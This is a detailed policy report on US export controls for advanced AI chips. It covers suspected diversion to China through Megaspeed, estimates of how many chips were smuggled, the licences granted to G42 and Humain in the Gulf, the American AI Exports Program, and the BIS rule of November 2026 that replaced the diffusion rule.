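Megaspeed raised more flags than any other buyer here, and is the only one that has not been charged. It became South-East Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in under three years, and imported more than its known data centres appeared to be running, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which cites Bloomberg. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, citing The New York Times, puts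 its spending at roughly $2 billion. Thairath Online reports that the imports were worth many thousands of times its cash, and that it did not explain who was paying. The flags were that it was a new buyer, its parent was unclear, and there was an apparent gap between its imports and its data centre capacity. As a cloud provider, it should also have had to say who its users were.

The gap in capacity could have an innocent explanation, such as servers in storage or in a building reporters did not find. Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The following month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. No charges had been reported by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes'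 *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found too little evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for playing down her role in the company, and the government barred her from returning. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Nvidia stopped selling only after officials had asked for its records, although Megaspeed's youth and rapid growth had been visible from the start.

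### Estimates of the total

If the allegations are true, court cases give a minimum for the number of chips diverted to China. EarthMade ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, and with eight chips per server, the $510 million in the Supermicro case would have bought about 14,500 chips and EarthMade's $300 million about 8,500. Adding Janford's 400 chips and Hao Global's first shipment brings the total to roughly 24,000. If all $2.5 billion of Supermicro's servers and all 7,000 of Hao Global's chips had reached China, the total would be about 87,000. Both totals may be too high for these cases because newer servers cost more, but they exclude any smuggling that investigators missed.

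Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist tried to include those in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Using indirect evidence such as press reports, they estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The width of that range is more informative than the median. In July 2025 the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China in about three months. The Supermicro indictment makes this estimate more plausible, since it alleges that one network accounted for half that amount in a few weeks of the same period.

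Nvidia told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled parts makes no technical or economic sense, partly because the company does not repair restricted products. Lennart Heim, an independent analyst, agrees that schemes the size of Hao Global's are unlikely to supply the huge clusters that the most advanced models need, but he thinks they could still supply research institutes or military users, who often need far fewer chips.

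### Seeing past the first buyer

Sellers object that BIS is asking them to police buyers they never deal with. Nvidia sells mainly to server makers and other partners, which sell to resellers, which sell to users, and each company knows little about buyers beyond its own customers. Governments also struggle to trace the chips. Bangkok Post's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* reports that after Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone to Malaysia, its law minister said he did not know whether the servers had stayed there. The first buyer may also be in the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that CBS News found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in South-East Asia.

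The objection is strong for Nvidia but weaker for the company that sells to the suspicious buyer. Grunewald takes a similar view and does not blame Nvidia if a server builder neglects its checks. BIS added binding duties to carry out such checks in November 2026, but they too depend on what the buyer discloses.

Checking the location of the chip itself would avoid that dependence. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away by cable. A reply from Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least about 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot speed the reply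 up.

Such a test would have exposed Supermicro's replicas, which could not have responded. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that works in a similar way, which customers could choose to install. A smuggler would not install it, so the method works only if the seller or the law requires it. The key must also stay secret, because anyone who copied it could respond from Johor while the chip was in Shenzhen. A chip that stays offline cannot respond, so the seller would have to treat a missing response as a red flag and ask to see the server running.

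## The Gulf chip agreements and the licences that followed

In the week Commerce announced it would not enforce the diffusion rule, companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced some of the largest AI chip projects outside the United States. Chip exports to both countries still needed licences under the 2023 chip controls. The main Gulf buyers waited six months for their first approvals.

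### What each part of a deal commits anyone to do

A Gulf chip deal has three parts, and only the licence allows anyone to ship a chip:

| Part | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Political agreement | Sets out what each government intends to do | US officials can still refuse a licence |
| Commercial contract | Can oblige the buyer to pay and the supplier to deliver | The supplier cannot lawfully ship without a licence |
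| Export licence | Lets an exporter send a stated quantity to a named recipient, on conditions | Nobody has to buy or ship, and BIS can suspend or revoke it |

A company that breaks a licence condition violates the EAR and can be penalised by BIS, but BIS cannot penalise anyone for breaking a promise that appears only in the political agreement. If the UAE failed to invest in the United States as promised, Washington's main remedy would be to withhold the next licence.

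The order of these parts can vary. The UAE's deal began with an agreement between governments. In Saudi Arabia, the company deals came first, and the Commerce Department cited a US-Saudi AI partnership agreement when it approved exports in November 2025.

### The announcements of May 2025

Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced two partnerships on 13 May. Nvidia (2025) said it and Humain planned data centres of up to 500 megawatts, running "several hundred thousand" chips within five years. The first phase would use 18,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced chip. Humain and AMD (2025) said they would together invest up to $10 billion in another 500 megawatts over the same period. Both chipmakers classed these plans as forward-looking statements, a legal term for predictions that may not come true.

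Two days later, President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. The builder is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), American companies would operate the data centres. The computing power would go to large US cloud companies and other approved cloud providers.

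Neither government said how many chips were involved. According to press reports that month, a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for US companies. A Reuters story, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), gave the number less precisely as "hundreds of thousands". An unnamed source told The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, only that approved Emirati companies would get "the chips they need".

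| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 5-gigawatt campus with a 1-gigawatt first phase | Both governments |
| Several hundred thousand Nvidia chips for Humain over five years | Company plan |
| Up to $10 billion and 500 megawatts from Humain and AMD | Company plan |
| Up to 500,000 chips a year for the UAE, a fifth for G42 | Press reports |

### The first licences

In September 2025, four months after the announcements, Microsoft became the first company to receive licences for the UAE under the second Trump administration. Press reports in October said that Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted the UAE to finalise its promised US investments before he approved more licences. If so, he was using the licences to enforce a promise that he could not enforce through the political agreement alone.

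Microsoft measures its licences in equivalents of the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. The Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, and the September licences allowed the equivalent of 60,400 more, in the form of GB300s. Because a GB300 is many times as powerful as an A100, the actual number of new chips is probably between 5,000 and 8,000.

Semafor reported on 10 November, in *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), that a Microsoft executive predicted the company's licence would be a "first step" towards approvals for other US companies and possibly G42. Nine days later, the US Commerce Department approved sales to both G42 and Humain. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

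The same day, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many as Commerce had just approved. The announced purchases therefore add up to far more than the buyers could legally receive.

### Licence-free access for approved buyers in the UAE

In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences for a short list of recipients in the UAE. Its final rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), also moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which consists mostly of close US allies. Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only member of A:5 that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes. BIS cited the country's help in the war with Iran that began in February 2026.

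When BIS moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5, it added a special provision that kept the 2023 licence requirement for all but approved recipients. Without that provision, the move would have ended the requirement. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes chip access as limited to approved entities.

| Recipient in the UAE | Licence for advanced AI chips from 10 July 2026 |
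|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not needed |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | Not needed until 6 April 2027, unless BIS changes the date |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | Needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| State-owned companies, government contractors and all others | Needed, unless BIS adds them to the list |

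For the most powerful chips, BIS relied on the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement. It said it was enforcing this requirement only for the countries already covered in 2023, for Chinese-owned buyers and now for unapproved buyers in the UAE. This settled the doubt the 31 May guidance had left about ordinary Emirati companies.

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. If Core42 bought servers for an unlisted Emirati bank to install in its own building, the seller would still need a licence. The catch-all controls on weapons and military-intelligence uses still apply. But the rule does not limit quantity, so the ceiling of 35,000 no longer restricts G42's purchases for use in the UAE.

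The expiry date gives G42 a reason to change its ownership, because G42 and Core42 will have to apply to stay on the list if they do not become US companies by 6 April 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company owned mainly by US investors. This might make American supervision easier, though the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi.

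Saudi Arabia received no similar upgrade, so Humain still depends on licences.

### What had arrived by late 2026

The UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The embassy does not say how many chips arrived or who received them. Microsoft had already been importing advanced chips into the country under its earlier licences.

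In May 2025, Al Otaiba said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) that 200 megawatts of the campus were planned for 2026. The embassy later said that the first stage would be 500 megawatts, a tenth of the planned campus, and that it was under construction and due in 2026. The due date does not prove that any servers are running.

In Saudi Arabia, data centre equipment based on AMD's MI355X chip was in service by the end of August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. AMD originally promised "multi-exaflop capacity" by early 2026. An exaflop is a million trillion operations per second. About 400 MI355X chips provide one at 16-bit precision, so a few thousand chips or fewer could meet AMD's promise.

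Humain announced a further Nvidia project in October 2026, with around 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts. Work was to start that quarter and large-scale deployment in mid-2027 (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, 2026). An unnamed US customer will use 50 of the 84 megawatts (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). With the first phase's 18,000 chips, the project brings Humain's total to about 45,000, more than the 35,000 GB300 equivalents approved in November 2025. Humain will therefore probably need another approval, unless it already has an undisclosed one or the US customer obtains its own.

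These 27,000 chips also give a sense of the campus's scale. They need about 3.1 kilowatts each, including whatever Humain counts in its 84 megawatts:

84,000 kW ÷ 27,000 chips ≈ 3.1 kW per chip

35,000 chips × 3.1 kW ≈ 109 megawatts

At that rate, the whole 5-gigawatt campus could run about 1.6 million chips, and the chips approved for G42 in November 2025 would use about 2 per cent of its capacity.

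Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia in November 2026 added some uncertainty. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told Hancock that the deals are based on agreements between governments and should survive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but focus more on compliance and make fewer new announcements.

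### The published conditions

Commerce made the November 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. It said BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that officials had not settled every detail when they announced the approvals. Outsiders can infer some of the conditions from other documents.

Microsoft and G42 signed an assurance agreement in 2024, after consulting the US and UAE governments. It commits them to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and customer checks. Microsoft calls it binding, but it is a contract between two companies and covers only their operations. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) also commits the campus to "robust US security standards", but does not name them.

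G42 is testing a system that tracks the work done on its US chips and uses cryptography to verify who is using them. The system would let US officials see in real time whether an unauthorised customer had gained access. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised it but described it as voluntary. G42 could presumably abandon it without breaking the law, unless BIS has made it a condition of an approval.

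The two governments promised to prevent diversion and to strengthen customer checks. The public documents contain no explicit ban on renting computing power to Chinese companies. Checking customers' compliance with US law would not have stopped most such rentals in 2025, because they were legal. The governments could still have excluded Chinese customers through their choice of approved cloud providers or in unpublished licence terms.

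In May 2025 the White House said the UAE would build or finance US data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) reported that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments. BIS gave no schedule and did not say how it would count a data centre that investors would have built anyway.

### How the quantities compare with the diffusion rule

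The approvals have to be converted into TPP before they can be compared with the diffusion rule's limits. Nvidia advertises about 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second for a GB300, and multiplying by the bit length of 4 gives a TPP of 60,000. The result at 8 or 16 bits is about 40,000, but the highest value counts. An A100, by comparison, has a TPP of 4,992.

| Approval or reported allowance | Million TPP | Multiple of the ordinary three-year country limit (790) |
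|---|---:|---:|
| Microsoft in the UAE, Biden-era licences | 107 | 0.1 |
| Microsoft in the UAE, September 2025 | 302 | 0.4 |
| G42, November 2025 | 2,100 | 2.7 |
| Humain, November 2025 | 2,100 | 2.7 |
| G42's reported share, per year | 6,000 | 7.6 |
| Reported allowance for the whole UAE, per year | 30,000 | 38 |

The figures are approximate. Microsoft does not explain how it converts GB300s into A100s. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two processors, and the figures for G42 and Humain would double if that is the meaning here. The last two rows assume that every chip is a GB300, but even if they were all H100s, 500,000 chips in one year would be ten times what the diffusion rule normally allowed a country over three years.

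The November approvals allowed G42 and Humain 2,100 million TPP each, more than the 1,580 million available under the diffusion rule to a country that gave security assurances. But each company could have applied under the rule for a national authorisation, whose ceiling was due to rise from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. The rule might therefore have allowed the same amount, though perhaps later.

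Microsoft would probably have had little trouble either. With a universal authorisation, it could have kept up to 7 per cent of its AI computing power in the UAE. Its 409 million TPP there would have been within that limit if it owned the equivalent of at least about 370,000 H100s worldwide, which is plausible for a company of its size.

Under the reported allowance, G42's share for one year would exceed the highest ceiling the diffusion rule set for any single company in a middle-group country. Since July 2026, G42 and the listed US companies have had no published ceiling in the UAE.

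### The arguments over deal-by-deal licensing

Supporters argue that the deals give Washington leverage. The UAE promised investment in US data centres, and G42 began building a tracking system that no published regulation required. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) presents the November approvals as part of a wider "compute diplomacy". Soliman, whom the UAE Embassy quotes, has argued that Gulf data centres aligned with American companies would help the United States outcompete China across the Middle East, Africa and South Asia.

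The leverage comes from the licence requirement, not from the deals. The diffusion rule used it too, when it offered to double a country's limit in return for security assurances. Each concession reduces that leverage. After July 2026, Amazon and OpenAI no longer needed licences in the UAE, so BIS could not withhold them. It kept more influence over G42, whose access expires in April 2027, and over Humain, which still has to apply.

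Deals can also be faster than rules. The administration took eighteen months to replace the diffusion rule, while Microsoft got its licences in four months and G42 in six. Four to six months is still slow for a licence, and the first chips the ambassador mentioned took about a year to arrive. The diffusion rule's special authorisations had been open to applicants since January 2025, although nobody knows how long BIS would have taken to approve G42.

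A deal can fit a country better than a rule that puts more than a hundred countries in one group. Unlike most countries in the diffusion rule's middle group, the UAE has its own export control system, a resident US export control officer and a history of several years of negotiations with Washington. But Commerce approved the same quantity of chips for G42 and Humain, on the same day and in the same words. Officials published nothing to show whether they had tailored the security terms to each company.

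This secrecy is a serious weakness. A company in another country cannot tell what it would have to do to receive 35,000 chips, and Congress cannot easily check whether a buyer has met its conditions. The July rule partly addresses the problem by naming the approved recipients and letting others apply. But BIS will judge applications case by case, based on US national security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's compliance record, so officials keep almost as much discretion as before.

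Under the July rule, the commerce secretary decides on new recipients within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. Ordinary licence applications can also go to the Defense and Energy departments. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the administration would no longer have room to debate companies such as G42, whose licences had been contentious partly because the companies might serve Chinese customers.

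Private interests make the lack of a public standard more troubling. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Warren said the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had also secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty, and that Trump had made $263 million in connection with the deal. She called the July rule corrupt, and Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it "could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme".

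The White House denies any conflict of interest, and the text of the rule contains no evidence that the payments influenced it. The UAE's help against Iran is also a plausible reason for better treatment. That help explains the access to military goods more easily than it explains the sentence promising MGX favourable reviews, for which BIS gave no separate reason. A published test that any investment firm could meet would have made the suspicion much easier to dismiss.

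Critics also object to moving so much computing power abroad. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that being a good partner against Iran did not prove that the UAE could "keep a data center secure". Supporters reply that American companies will run much of the campus and that the UAE will match the campus's capacity in the United States. If the match is one for one, half of the new capacity will be on US soil, the same minimum share that the diffusion rule set for US companies with a universal authorisation. But that rule counted the computing power a company had, whereas the UAE has promised investment, so the chips in Abu Dhabi could be running years before the matching data centres in the United States are finished.

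## From single deals to a general export policy

In July 2025, two months after the Gulf announcements, the White House published its AI Action Plan for promoting American AI to allies in general. The plan called on the Commerce and State departments to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages", the news site MeriTalk reported. A full-stack package contains everything a customer needs to run AI, from chips to finished applications. The plan also recommended stricter enforcement of chip controls, including work on chips that can verify their own location.

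President Trump's executive order of 23 July, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), gave Commerce 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. Commerce also drafted a rule to replace the diffusion rule. The draft would have required US permission for nearly all AI chip exports, but Commerce withdrew it in March 2026 before publishing it.

### How the American AI Exports Program works

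The International Trade Administration (ITA), the part of Commerce that promotes US exports, runs the programme. Companies form a consortium and propose a package, and the commerce secretary decides whether supporting it is in the national interest. US diplomats then offer the selected packages to foreign governments and companies as a menu. Each package must cover five layers:

1. hardware, such as chips, servers and networking, together with storage and cloud services;
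2. systems for preparing and labelling data;
3. AI models;
4. security for the models and systems;
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each consortium to have an American lead company and to include the largest supplier in each layer. Companies from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China, may not take part as members, subcontractors or local partners. An American company could build a package around an openly published French model, but not one from China's DeepSeek.

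Commerce presumes that a package has enough US content if at least 51 per cent of the value of its hardware comes from manufacturing in the United States. This test is hard to meet because chips are often the most expensive part of AI hardware, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. If a package's hardware cost $100 million and $65 million of that paid for chips made in Taiwan, the US share would be about 35 per cent even if American factories made everything else. Commerce could still select the package, because failing the test does not disqualify it.

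The department can also make exceptions for foreign "national champion enterprises", but only in their home countries. Under this exception, a French company could supply the main hardware or the models in a package for France, but not in one for Germany.

### What selection offers

Selected consortia can receive introductions to foreign officials, faster review of licence applications and priority referrals for federal finance. The executive order lists loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies as forms of support. Several agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, provide these, but each still decides under its own rules, and ITA does not promise finance or a licence.

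For chips, the programme changes how quickly BIS considers an application, but not whether the exporter needs a licence or what standard BIS applies. BIS cannot complete its review by the time a package is added to the menu, because a consortium can apply to the programme without naming a buyer.

The value of faster licensing therefore depends on the customer's country. Suppose a Saudi hospital group and a Kenyan ministry each choose a package with 2,000 H100s. The Saudi sale needs a licence under the 2023 controls, so priority review could save the consortium months. The Kenyan sale would have needed one only under the diffusion rule, which BIS did not enforce, so faster review would not help. Help with financing might matter much more to the ministry.

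The programme also gives no general answer to the security questions that the Gulf deals raised. Consortia must describe their cybersecurity measures and systems for complying with export controls. But the call for proposals sets no limit on the number of chips a country may receive and no common standard for guarding a foreign data centre. The executive order simply requires proposals to comply with the existing controls.

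### Applications and selections

Commerce launched the programme in October 2025 and asked for public comments in the Federal Register on how to design the call for proposals. It announced the call on 16 March 2026 in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) and accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June.

Consortia submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times as many as officials had expected, the news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that Commerce and the State Department were short of staff for this kind of work.

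ITA planned to check each application for completeness within 14 business days and decide on it within another 60 days. On that schedule, a consortium that filed a complete application on the last day would have had an answer by about 19 September. Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, almost sixteen months after the executive order. The general programme was much slower than the single deal with G42, which had waited six months for its first chip approval.

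By then the department had renamed it the American SI Exports Program. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. One of the 33 packages comes from the software company Salesforce, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). The package combines Salesforce's cloud system and AI agent platform with models from Salesforce and other developers. If the servers stay in the United States, a foreign customer can use such a package without anyone exporting a chip.

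Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. That bears out a concern that Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Tawil (2026) raised five months earlier in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*. They argued that the administration should use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Public money and diplomatic effort achieve little if the customer would have bought the same product without them.

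ITA partly anticipated this objection. In the call for proposals, it said a package would generally have a stronger case if US support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. But ITA did not require this, and Commerce can select a package for any market. ITA also set no limit on the number of selections, and priority treatment is worth less to each consortium when dozens of others have it too.

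The first round was for "pre-set" consortia, which offer a complete package to many possible buyers. Commerce scheduled a second phase to open on 30 November for "on-demand" consortia, which form to pursue a single deal and need not cover all five layers. The second phase brings the programme closer to the deal-by-deal approach of the Gulf agreements. The selections are recent, and no completed sale from the menu appears to be public yet.

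### Agreements outside the Gulf

The State Department has pursued its own AI agreements with allies, chiefly through Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI and its supply chains. It announced the group's expansion in June 2026 (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). In August it launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). Neither step changed the licence requirements for chips, because only BIS can amend the EAR.

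### The draft replacement rule

BIS promised a simpler replacement for the diffusion rule in a May 2025 press release, but it was more cautious in the government's spring 2025 list of planned regulations. There, it said it intended to rescind "portions" of the rule and create a "more streamlined framework" for deploying US AI technology abroad, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). Officials were therefore considering keeping part of the Biden system from an early stage.

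On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews major regulations. Other agencies can comment during such a review, before the public sees the text. Journalists obtained details of the draft within about a week.

Companies would have needed US permission for virtually all AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The conditions would have become stricter as the number of chips rose. Alper and Nellis of Reuters, citing a document the agency had seen, reported that a foreign company seeking up to 100,000 chips would have had to get its government to provide assurances to the United States. For installations of up to 200,000 chips, US export control officials could also have required visits.

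The withdrawn plan would have required buyers of large quantities of AI chips, even those from close allied countries, to invest in data centres in the United States, according to a republished version of Reuters' later story, *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026).

### How the draft compared with the diffusion rule

The draft resembled the diffusion rule in its worldwide licensing and its use of government assurances. The main differences were in how it treated allies and large orders:

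| Feature | Diffusion rule | Draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Companies from close allies | Exempt from licences if they met certain conditions | Needed permission |
| Large orders | Fixed ceilings for countries and companies | More conditions as the number of chips rose |
| Government assurances | Doubled a country's ordinary limit | Required for orders of up to 100,000 chips |
| Investment in the United States | No such condition for foreign buyers | Required for large purchases |

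Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* called the draft considerably stricter than the diffusion rule. That is right for close allies but doubtful for many other countries. For example, a German company could have bought 50,000 GB300s for a data centre in Germany without a licence under the diffusion rule. The draft would have required US permission and assurances from the German government.

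An Indian company that wanted 150,000 GB300s would have been in the opposite position. At 60,000 TPP per chip, the order comes to 9,000 million TPP, more than eleven times the diffusion rule's ordinary limit for all of India over three years. It also exceeds the 5,064 million that a single company with a national authorisation could have had there by 2027. The diffusion rule would have blocked the order, whereas under the draft BIS could have approved it if the company and its government met the conditions.

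The draft would also have applied parts of the Gulf deals to everyone. According to the document Reuters saw, the administration had already required government assurances from Saudi Arabia before letting it buy advanced chips. Commerce has not published the terms of the Saudi approvals, so this is one of the few public indications of what they contain. The draft's investment condition resembles the UAE's promise to match its own data centres with investment in American ones.

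Other countries would have learned from a published rule what Washington expected of them, which they did not learn from the Gulf deals. The rule would have helped less where its requirements were vague, because a buyer can plan for a site visit more easily than for an investment of unspecified size. It would also have given officials a say over every large data centre built with American chips, even in countries where there was little risk of diversion.

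Saif Khan, a national security official under President Biden who now works at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the rule could help the government deal with diversion to China and make the construction of the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he considered its licence requirements "overly broad".

The draft would also have made the AI Exports Program more valuable to its members. If almost every sale had needed a licence, a consortium with priority review would have had an advantage over its competitors in nearly every country.

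### Why Commerce withdrew the draft

Commerce withdrew the draft on Friday 13 March, fifteen days after submitting it. The notice on the budget office's website gave no reason, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026) reports. An administration official said that evening that the rule had been only a draft and discussions of it were preliminary, according to *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

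The republished Reuters story opens by saying that officials set the plan aside "as perhaps being too burdensome". Freifeld's original report does not contain this line, so the republishing website may have added it. It is still a plausible guess. The draft, like the diffusion rule, placed new demands on close allies, so critics could have repeated the administration's own complaints about that rule.

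Officials in the administration may also have disagreed about whether to restrict or promote exports. Commerce announced the call for export packages on the Monday after the withdrawal. But the department had been preparing the call since October, so the timing is weak evidence that one policy displaced the other.

In *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), Chemical Facility Security News expected BIS to resubmit a revised version "sooner rather than later". It took another eight months, and the rule BIS adopted in November added a licence requirement for five countries rather than the whole world. Single deals also continued. Later that month, the Commerce Department (2026) announced an agreement with Qatar to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars.

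## The November 2026 rule that formally ended the diffusion rule

BIS released its replacement rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. The new rule deleted most of the diffusion rule and added two licence requirements. One covers chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other D:5 countries, and the other covers chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

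Early coverage confused the rule's status. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, says the rule takes effect immediately, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) calls it temporary. The rule is an interim final rule, as the diffusion rule was. It binds companies and has no expiry date, but BIS may revise it after reading the comments.

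### What BIS removed and what it kept

The rule chiefly deleted the worldwide licence requirement for chips under 3A090.a. This left the country limits without a purpose, because they only governed how BIS would treat applications that most exporters no longer have to make. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS restored the older requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. A distributor that ships 5,000 H100s to an ordinary Polish buyer now complies with the published regulations and no longer has to rely on a promise whose validity GAO had questioned.

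BIS also deleted 4E091, the control list's only entry for model weights. This changed little in practice, because BIS had never enforced it. A US developer can place the weights of its best closed model in a data centre in India without a licence, unless the developer knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use or another general restriction applies.

The November 2026 rule also removed several of the diffusion rule's licence exceptions. Morrison Foerster names only the chip manufacturing exception as kept, so the small-order exception is presumably gone. The manufacturing exception became more useful when the rest of the diffusion rule ended. Without it, a firm in Malaysia that tests or assembles chips for foreign customers could have needed a licence for each batch under the new country requirement.

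BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which the Biden administration wrote for the diffusion rule. The Trump administration's new controls depend on that reach because the older destination test covered none of the five newly controlled countries. If BIS had gone back to that test, a chip sent from Taiwan to São Paulo might have been outside its jurisdiction.

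### Computing power for Chinese companies

Since 2009, BIS had treated renting computing power as outside the EAR. It kept that position and applied the new licence requirement to the chips instead. Under § 744.24, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. In its May 2025 statement on model training, BIS had required a licence only where someone knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use. The new control has no such condition, so it also covers civilian uses such as a shopping assistant.

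*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) introduces the control as one on data centres "in arms-embargoed nations", which fits the older controls better. The new control covers data centres anywhere outside the United States, depending on where their customers are headquartered.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. Dividing by the TPP of each chip gives the largest number that a data centre can supply without crossing the line:

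| Chip | TPP per chip | Largest number within the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 |
| GB300 | about 60,000 | about 200 |

A set of 758 H100s fills about 95 standard eight-chip servers and draws roughly one megawatt. In its May 2025 diversion guidance, BIS had asked sellers to examine data centres above ten megawatts more closely.

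The threshold is also low compared with what the most advanced models need. The diffusion rule drew its line for model weights at 10²⁶ training operations. If the chips do useful work at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a data centre at the threshold would need more than ten years to reach that figure:

758 chips × 989 trillion operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (3.0 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 10.6 years

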